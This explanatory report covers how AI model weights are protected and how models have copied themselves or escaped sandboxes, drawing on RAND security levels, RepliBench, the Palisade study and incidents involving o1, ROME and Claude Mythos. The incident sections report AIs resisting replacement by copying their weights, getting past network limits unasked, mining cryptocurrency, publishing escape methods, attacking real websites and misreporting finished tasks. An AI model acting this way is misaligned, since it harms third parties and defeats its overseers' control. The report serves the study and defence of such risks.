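A developer has to protect every route to the weights, because a thief can use whichever is weakest. If a less secure copy exists, for example, the thief can ignore the well-guarded one. SL2 leaves a particularly large gap because it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

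In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being. Customers need a commercial model to be available online, and no existing product could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest attackers. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better read as informed proposals than as tested designs.

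*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers the top level and describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. It is mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, whose models would be worth more as researchers than as products. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still ranks protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and proposes hardware designed to enforce that protection.

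### The levels that developers have reached

AI companies do not generally publish their RAND security levels, so most of what is known comes from outsiders' estimates. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. Lisa Thiergart, in the talk *Security*, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. These estimates are impressions rather than audits, but none suggests that a leading company could keep out a capable state that had made stealing its weights a priority.

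Anthropic has made one of the more specific public claims about protecting model weights. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a grade in its own safety policy, although it had not yet determined that the model required that level. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's full list of attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop: activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The list does not include states that devise new attacks specifically for Anthropic.

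That may fall just short of SL3, because SL3 covers insiders in general and Anthropic was still working on its defences against the more sophisticated ones. The claim is also the company's own assessment.

Whether SL3 is enough depends on what a thief would do with the model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 suits current models because the main worry is criminals stealing the weights and publishing them. It adds that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone while less careful rivals are racing it. The argument about competition is reasonable, but it leaves little to stop the most capable thieves until companies or governments act together.

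### File size as a defence

The sheer size of model weights helps protect them from theft. A frontier model takes up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), and sending that much data out of a guarded data centre takes time and may attract attention. Anthropic adds to this protection by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which makes unusually large flows stand out so that security systems can block them. In 2025 the company called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them so tight that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed.

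*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakens this protection. The paper estimated that a thief could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would cut the time to send it out from months to days.

A shorter transfer matters because each extra day is another chance to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection per day. If that chance were 1%, for example, a thief who needed 180 days would finish undetected about 16% of the time, and one who needed a sixteenth as long would nearly always succeed:

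0.99^180 ≈ 0.16, but 0.99^11 ≈ 0.90

The exact figures for a frontier model are uncertain. The 16-fold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the test measured how closely the restored weights matched the originals, but not how well the restored model worked. The calculation also assumes that the thief already has access to the server. Even so, a developer setting limits on network traffic can't safely assume that a thief must send the full file. Those limits also don't stop someone who can carry a disk out of the building, which is one reason RAND's higher security levels include guards and searches for unauthorised devices.

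Brown and colleagues found forensic watermarks the most promising defence. A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies where a copy came from. It is cheap and survives a fair amount of tampering, but it helps only after the theft. Investigators of the Singapore SARS case used similar evidence when they matched the patient's virus to the strain his institute grew.

### Distillation

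A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

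Distillation usually yields a worse model than theft does, because the imitations typically perform well below the original, as Brown and colleagues note. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 attacks, but securing the weights does not prevent it, because the attacker collects the model's answers through the same service that ordinary customers use. A developer has to look for suspicious accounts and limit the number of queries from each one, so distillation is closer to the misuse of a public product than to an escape.

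A rival might also want the research methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. But anyone who obtains it still has to pay to train a model.

### Biosecurity and open-weight release

Biologists distinguish biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents with dangerous organisms, from biosecurity, which aims to stop people from stealing or misusing them. A laboratory needs both, and a locked door serves both purposes. But only biosecurity has to deal with an opponent who adapts, such as a thief who finds one door locked and tries another.

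Weight theft is mainly comparable to biosecurity, because the number of attempts depends on who wants the model. Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate an infection rate from past accidents because laboratories make similar mistakes year after year. A past rate of theft would be a much poorer guide, since more people will want a model as it becomes more capable. Accordingly, biosafety levels are based on the danger of the organism and the work, while RAND's levels are based on how capable the thief is. RAND's levels also leave open which models need which level.

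Accidents can also make theft easier. RAND's list of attacks includes exploiting badly configured systems and insecure spare copies of the weights, which result from the sort of mistake that biosafety rules try to prevent. Many of the barriers to theft would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out.

The comparison with biosecurity is strained when developers release model weights openly. AI developers regularly publish capable models for anyone to download, while no responsible laboratory offers dangerous pathogens to anyone who asks. RAND points out that guarding a copy of a model has no value once the model is public. Security therefore protects only the abilities that closed models have and open ones lack. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of closed models at less than a year. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026)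 calculated that the lead was about three months by December.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to prepare, for example by fixing software the new models can break into. A developer's unreleased models may also be further ahead than its public ones. An open-weight developer can test a model and remove dangerous material from its training data before publishing it. A thief, however, takes a closed model as it is, without the filters its developer runs alongside it, and may tell nobody.

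## Tests of whether models can and would copy themselves out

The likelihood of self-exfiltration depends on whether models can do it and whether they would try. As of early December 2026, models can copy themselves between poorly defended machines when someone tells them to. Some have tried to copy their weights out in experiments that gave them a reason to. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case outside a test.

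### RepliBench

Moving a file to another computer is only one part of replication. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of 20 families of tasks covering what a model would need to spread across the internet on its own. The model would have to get hold of its own weights, install itself on new computers, obtain the money or computing power to keep running, and stop people from shutting it down. The tasks include opening a cloud computing account and getting weights off a server with defences of varying strength. The tests took place in a sandbox, mostly with simulated versions of outside services.

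UK AISI tested seven models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. This is a lenient standard. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts at a task would still meet it:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

A lenient test is reasonable as an early warning, because a real agent might get several tries. However, a failed attempt on a real system could alert the system's owner.

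The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial firms use, often because they drew crude fake ID cards. They also struggled to get past realistic defences around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

Failure on these tests is more informative than success, because a model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate, while passing each task separately does not show that it can do them all in sequence. Failures still need careful interpretation, since not all of them came from a lack of ability. Some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and others correctly identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue.

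Scores on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to a later UK AISI report cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Developers can therefore rely less on the argument that their models are incapable of self-replication. Over roughly the same period, the leading companies loosened their formal limits on this ability. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects release decisions, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards.

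### The Palisade study

Air and colleagues did their work for Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California. They wanted to test the whole process instead of its parts, so their agents had to break into the destination machine before copying themselves to it. In an earlier experiment by another team, an open-weight model had copied itself in 70% of attempts, but that team had given it direct access to the destination machine.

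Most runs used two simulated machines on an isolated network. The first held the agent's tools and a set of model weights. The second ran a website in which the researchers had planted one easy security flaw, and it had no other defences. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model there, and the agent got no help after that. A run succeeded if the installed model answered a request.

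Only some of the models copied themselves. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models ran on the first machine and could copy their own weights. Claude and GPT ran on their developers' servers and could not reach their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of the largest Qwen model to install instead. The study's best-known result, a rise in success rate from 6% to 81% in under a year, comes from successive versions of Claude Opus installing that Qwen model.

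| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
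| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% reflects improvement in moving a large file and getting complicated software running on an unfamiliar machine, and has little to do with hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of the installed models worked. Because the break-in was easy from the start, the figures are a poor guide to how these models would do against a well-defended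 target.

The stand-in weights also limit what the 81% figure shows about further spread. When Opus 4.6 succeeds, the result is a Qwen model, which would have to carry out the next break-in with its own abilities.

Air and colleagues did show that copies can make further copies. They saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set them against new targets, where the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. If the model got one try at each step, it would complete all three only about once in a thousand times:

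0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

However, an agent can try again, and a better model needs fewer tries. In a separate run, the researchers ran Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and gave it a single prompt. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different flaw. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

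All of this is self-replication, but it is not really self-exfiltration. Anyone can already download the Qwen weights, so copying them does not escape a developer's control. A closed model that copied out its own weights would escape that control, but none of the closed models in this study could access its own.

### Objections from security experts

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports reactions from people outside the project. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought the agents had carried out a sequence of fairly standard break-in steps, and that criminals using such agents were a more realistic worry than a model roaming the internet. Experts also said that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jamieson O'Reilly,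 an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

Air and colleagues concede that their targets had no firewall or intrusion detection and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the machine to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find a server with the right chips that it could reach and break into. The paper suggests that this search is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

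Their answer about network traffic is more persuasive. Companies that own suitable chips often move large models in their ordinary work, so one more transfer may not stand out. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. It would be harder for a model to leave unnoticed if its developer limited outgoing data from the systems holding its weights, as Anthropic does.

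Success rates would surely fall against a well-run company, as the experts say, but a model trying to spread could look for badly run ones instead. The number of weak targets with enough computing power therefore matters more than the strength of a typical network.

### Spreading to household devices

A model that could run on cheap devices would have many more places to copy itself. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated this possibility for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they split an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, it would take around five minutes to write a short paragraph.

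A separate experiment tested whether models could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 reached seven in the other trial and that it installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 was therefore spreading a substitute for itself, as Claude was in the Palisade study.

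Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, success at setting up a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. Nolan reports his reasons, which were that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the prompts told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The paper discloses the missing login. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the paper treats its results as an upper bound for that reason and states, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".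 Kurtzer's criticism applies better to the headline than to the experiment. Even if small models catch up with GLM-5.2 on schedule, they will have matched it at spreading between machines that require no login, and spreading to real devices would still require a break-in.

### Whether a model would try

In both studies people told the models to spread, so the results measure ability. The refusals in Palisade's runs give some evidence of how models respond to such an order. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 10%, while Opus 4 never refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none against the second and in 78% at the third step. Describing the task as a capture-the-flag exercise or a safety evaluation could get around Qwen's refusals. Such inconsistent refusals are a weak barrier, particularly in open-weight models, which users can train not to refuse.

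The best-known evidence of what models would do without such an order comes from two experiments in 2024, which Air and colleagues summarise. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, told models that they were going to be replaced, and some tried to copy their weights to an outside server. Anthropic trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

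In the control condition, without the documents, Claude 3 Opus almost never tried to leave. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a threat to a model's values can lead it to try, but very weak evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use. Apollo's test also supplied the threat, through its prompt. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to software for managing a group of machines. Running extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy demand on such systems, so a model may do this without trying to escape its developer.

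UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose to 60%. Its earlier account of RepliBench had suggested that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motivation, might be stopping models from copying themselves out. The later results count somewhat against that explanation but do not settle the question, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently there than elsewhere.

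Air and colleagues still expect the inclination to grow. Developers are training agents to pursue goals over longer periods, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it avoids being shut down and controls more resources. Training that rewards finished tasks could therefore also reward self-preservation. This is a plausible prediction about future training, but current evidence for it comes mostly from tests that put the model under threat.

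### Public cases

The closest real events to self-exfiltration so far have been break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, but that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

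The July statement says whether those models copied themselves out, but it gives little evidence about whether they would have if they could. The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the models probably could not reach their own weights.

Sourbut (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the wider record in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. According to Sourbut, who helped write RepliBench, AI agents have already broken into other systems and out of test environments, but full escape is still hypothetical. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, got out of a sandbox earlier in 2026 but did not transfer any weights, according to Air and colleagues.

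### What a copy would need to survive

An escaped copy would first need hardware to run on, which is a severe limit for the largest models. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one gigabyte per billion parameters. At that ratio, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up about 5,000 gigabytes and need more than 60 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Compression could reduce the number of chips, but the copy would still need a cluster of machines whose owner did not notice or did not object.

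Smaller models can run on many more devices, though with much less power. 量子位 describes a calculation based on Kimwolf, a criminal network that at its peak had infected more than 2 million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. That many boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but their combined output would only equal that of about 40 high-end chips. A model small enough for a single cheap device may not be useful for much. When Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that runs his house lights and gave it a list of three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

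Money is a smaller problem than hardware if the model is small. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. A copy that ran on hacked machines would not have to pay rent. For a copy that did, earning the money may be easier than setting up a way to pay, given how badly models did on identity checks in 2025. Anthropic reports that in one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. All of them failed, and it eventually found an email provider that did not ask for a number.

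A copy on a hacked machine lasts only until the owner finds it. An attentive owner could notice the heavy chip use from running the model or the network traffic from its search for new targets, but owners of TV boxes are seldom attentive. Zhou and Freeman estimate that copies spreading among such devices would take days to double, which is slow for malicious software. Even so, if the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become a million in about two months.

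Nobody could switch all those copies off from one place. Owners and security firms would have to remove them faster than they spread, much as health officials end an outbreak by bringing new infections below the number of recoveries. Closing a single security flaw usually slows an ordinary computer worm, which cannot look for another flaw the way a capable model could.

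## Early sandbox failures, from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

To spread, a model would first have to get out of the environment in which its developer runs it. Three developers have published early cases of a model getting past the limits of such an environment: OpenAI in 2024, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba in 2025, and Anthropic in 2026. Only Anthropic's case is clearly a sandbox escape, and the best-known part of it began with an instruction to escape. Retellings often describe all three as AI breaking free.

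### OpenAI's broken practice target

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. In the card for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) reported testing them on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises where the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text called the "flag".

In one challenge, the model had to find a flaw in software running in a container, a walled-off environment that shares a host machine with others. A bug in OpenAI's test system stopped the container from starting. The model searched the network for the target and found that a misconfiguration had left open the service that managed all the containers on the host. It briefly tried to repair the broken container, and when that failed, it used the service to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag.

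The model had gone beyond the exercise and reached the controls of the machine running it, but not OpenAI's other systems or the internet. OpenAI said that it did not rely on the containers, or on the virtual machine hosting them, to confine models, and that its test system had stayed secure. The company did not name the barrier it did rely on, so outsiders cannot check its account.

OpenAI classed the episode as reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. It judged the behaviour benign and typical of the troubleshooting it expects models to do. But it also saw elements of power seeking, because when the task proved impossible, the model gained more access and used it to reach the goal.

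Both descriptions seem right. An engineer sent to fix a faulty server might do much the same, but a contestant who took over the organisers' machine would be breaking the rules. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) similarly notes that only the flag counted towards the model's success. It also says the model essentially escaped its test environment, which goes too far, because the model used a service somebody had left open and OpenAI had put its main barrier elsewhere. The paper itself notes that the tests apparently ran on an isolated network.

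The model was also poor at hacking. The version involved, which lacked the final safety training, solved roughly 43% of school-level challenges, 7% of professional ones and none at university level, even with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk low. But a low score on hacking tests doesn't show that a model will stay inside a sandbox that has a gap, because finding an open service takes much less skill than breaking into a closed one.

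### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

The Alibaba-linked team was training ROME, an open-source agent meant mainly for programming. The training included reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME did its tasks in sandboxes, where it could run code.

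*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, reports that the first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that led to it.

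In the most serious instance, the agent opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone there control the machine from beyond the firewall. The team also found that chips reserved for training had been mining cryptocurrency, or doing calculations in exchange for digital money. This took computing power away from training and raised costs. The paper does not report how much was mined, who would have received the money, or who controlled the outside address.

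The evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic is fairly good, because the timing matched repeatedly and the logs were consistent with it. The paper includes no excerpts from those logs, so outsiders still depend on the team's reading of them. The reason for the behaviour is much less certain. The team calls the connections and the mining "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, which suggests that they were means to some other end. But it also says that the tasks did not require them, and it doesn't explain how mining could have improved the agent's score.

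The team reports that the task prompts did not ask for any of this, but an agent reads and runs much more than its prompt. The programming tasks came from real software projects and included material from more than 20,000 code repositories. A hidden instruction or a mining program in that material might have caused the same alerts, even if the agent started each action itself. Heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers ruled out such hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, and any other manipulation. The paper's account of the incident mentions an outside attack only as an early suspicion and then describes the evidence pointing to the agent, but it does not say that the researchers ruled out all manipulation.

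Readers proposed other explanations in a LessWrong discussion, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for …*. An outsider might have used prompt injection, an employee might have used the agent to mine cryptocurrency, or the report might be false. One commenter replied that competent researchers would have spotted an injected instruction or an employee's code in the logs. They probably would have spotted an obvious one, but nobody else can check unless the logs are published.

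It is also unclear whether ROME escaped from a sandbox in the strict sense. According to the paper, the team's sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access and contain an agent's failures. Traffic got out anyway, and the paper does not explain whether the agent defeated the restrictions or whether they were missing or too loose.

The team responded mainly with more training. It grouped the problems it found in its logs, built tasks containing similar temptations, and produced examples of an agent completing them safely. It also released ROME and used it in a product. In March 2026, Axios brought the incident to a wider audience with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. "Freed itself" is hard to justify, because the paper does not report that ROME copied itself or tried to avoid shutdown.

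### The Mythos Preview escape

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, describes a test in which another AI model played a user. An early version of Mythos Preview controlled a secured computer that was supposed to reach only a few chosen online services. The simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

Mythos Preview exploited weaknesses in several steps, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, all within its instructions. It then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic interpreted the posts as an attempt to demonstrate success and called them concerning. The posts could have shown a stranger or another model how to escape the same kind of sandbox.

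The model did not show that it could reach any of Anthropic's internal services or its own weights, which were on a separate, better-protected system. Anthropic therefore concluded, reasonably, that the model had not fully escaped containment.

Much of the coverage did not mention that Anthropic's test had instructed Mythos to get around the network restrictions. Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, a July article mainly about OpenAI, that Mythos had escaped and gained internet access it was not supposed to have so that it could email a researcher. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) gave a similar account and grouped the case with ROME's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* listed the escape among reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions.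 Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) mentioned the instruction but still described the internet access as unauthorised. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* was more careful. Its title is about the posts, and its description includes the instruction.

Mythos Preview was told to escape, so its escape is evidence of skill. How it behaves after finishing what it was told to do is a separate matter, for which the posts are the evidence. Readers told only that the model "broke out" will misunderstand both.

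### Unrequested escapes in training

Another part of the same system card gives better evidence about unrequested escapes. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training, used an older model to summarise them and flag surprising behaviour, and had researchers review the results. In some episodes, the model had got around network restrictions without being told to, using the same method as in the requested escape, and downloaded data from the internet that let it take a shortcut through its task.

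The model attempted to escape in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked. These rates are low, but training involves a huge number of episodes. At 0.01%, a sample of 300,000 episodes would contain about 30 successful escapes.

In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task. As far as anyone can tell, it got past the boundary for the same reason o1 did, because the boundary was blocking the task. This is less alarming than a plan to escape, but a model can end up on the internet without one.

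### The cases compared

The training episodes have their own row in the table because they differ from the requested escape on the most important point.

| Case | Was escape requested? | Was the barrier sound? | Who noticed? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | No; a management service was open by mistake | OpenAI, which did not explain how | OpenAI planned harder hacking tests |
| ROME | No | Unclear | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the training team | The team made new safety training data |
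| Mythos Preview, test | Yes, but publishing the method was not | No; it restricted access but had exploitable weaknesses | The researcher, from the model's email | Anthropic changed its training and warned partners |
| Mythos Preview, training | No | No; the same method worked | Researchers reviewing sampled transcripts | Anthropic changed its training |

None of these cases shows a model escaping a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that its sandboxes may sometimes be misconfigured in ways that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could exploit. Outside testers had found the model very good at escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations, but in a harder test it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current security updates.

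That result was a lower bound, because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much it could write. It also stopped being reassuring in July 2026, when Kahn and Forlini reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and then attacked Hugging Face.

Detection was inconsistent even when the barrier failed fairly obviously. ROME's trainers learned of the problem from a security system outside their training software. The Mythos Preview researcher learned of the escape because the model sent a message, as instructed, so the test provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would have noticed the escape if the model had not reported it. According to Anthropic, its automated monitoring of internal use did not cover training or most evaluations. Training had a separate monitor,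 which might not reliably catch rare incidents. Anthropic kept records of all its reinforcement learning and most of its evaluations, which staff could search afterwards.

Anthropic had also held back an early version of the model for 24 hours of tests before giving its staff wide access, its first review of this kind. The model refused to help steal weights, even under pressure. The company later admitted that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model. Such behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate in a day of testing.

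The developers mostly responded by trying to change the models. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times and considered the final version much improved, though not entirely free of the problem. It urged the partners who received the model not to use it where a reckless action could do lasting harm. Anthropic attributes the model's limited release largely to its hacking skills, though Tech Newsday gives its recklessness as a key reason.

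Anthropic also began using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. This is a sensible use of a model that is good at hacking, but it works only if the model reports what it finds. Anthropic acknowledges this, and expects the stronger sandboxes to hold unless the model consistently underperforms on purpose when looking for flaws.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model, meaning the one that best followed Anthropic's intentions, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It warned that the errors it had found in its safety processes would be unacceptable with more capable models. It later raised its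 rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cyber evaluations.

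## Cyber evaluations that were connected to the real internet

Mythos Preview had to exploit weaknesses in its sandbox to reach the internet. Other models in 2026 broke into strangers' computers without having to escape a sandbox first, because their test environments were already online. The internet access was deliberate in a test by UK AISI, but it was a mistake in tests built by the security firm Irregular, and that mistake affected four AI developers.

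### Irregular's test environments

Irregular builds practice networks on which AI developers measure how well their models can hack. Anthropic used them for capture-the-flag exercises before releasing new models. Anthropic told the models in every prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in a November interview that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that the firm fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

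Two of Anthropic's choices made the mistake more dangerous. It ran the models without the classifiers that protect its public products, much as laboratories relax their precautions for a pathogen they wrongly believe is dead. It also did not tell the models to limit where they looked for the flag, and a model that got stuck had a reason to search more widely.

Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, although each of the runs that went wrong involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026, only after OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July.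 The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

That first search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

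The wider search makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records hold many more cases like these, though a search by Claude could miss something that Claude does not recognise as harmful. The three incidents found in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. A useful failure rate would count only runs where the connection was open and the model had a reason to use it. There would be far fewer of those, so the rate would be much higher.

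### The four incidents at Anthropic

In one exercise, Irregular gave its fictional company almost the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7, the model under test, spent most of its time attacking the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company's website. It recognised the site was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records, read people's chat histories and deleted an account, and stopped only when the site's server no longer responded. The same mistake happened in four runs.

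Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. While attacking another fictional company, it found instructions for the company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and wait for its target to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, which included searching for a phone number and an email address.

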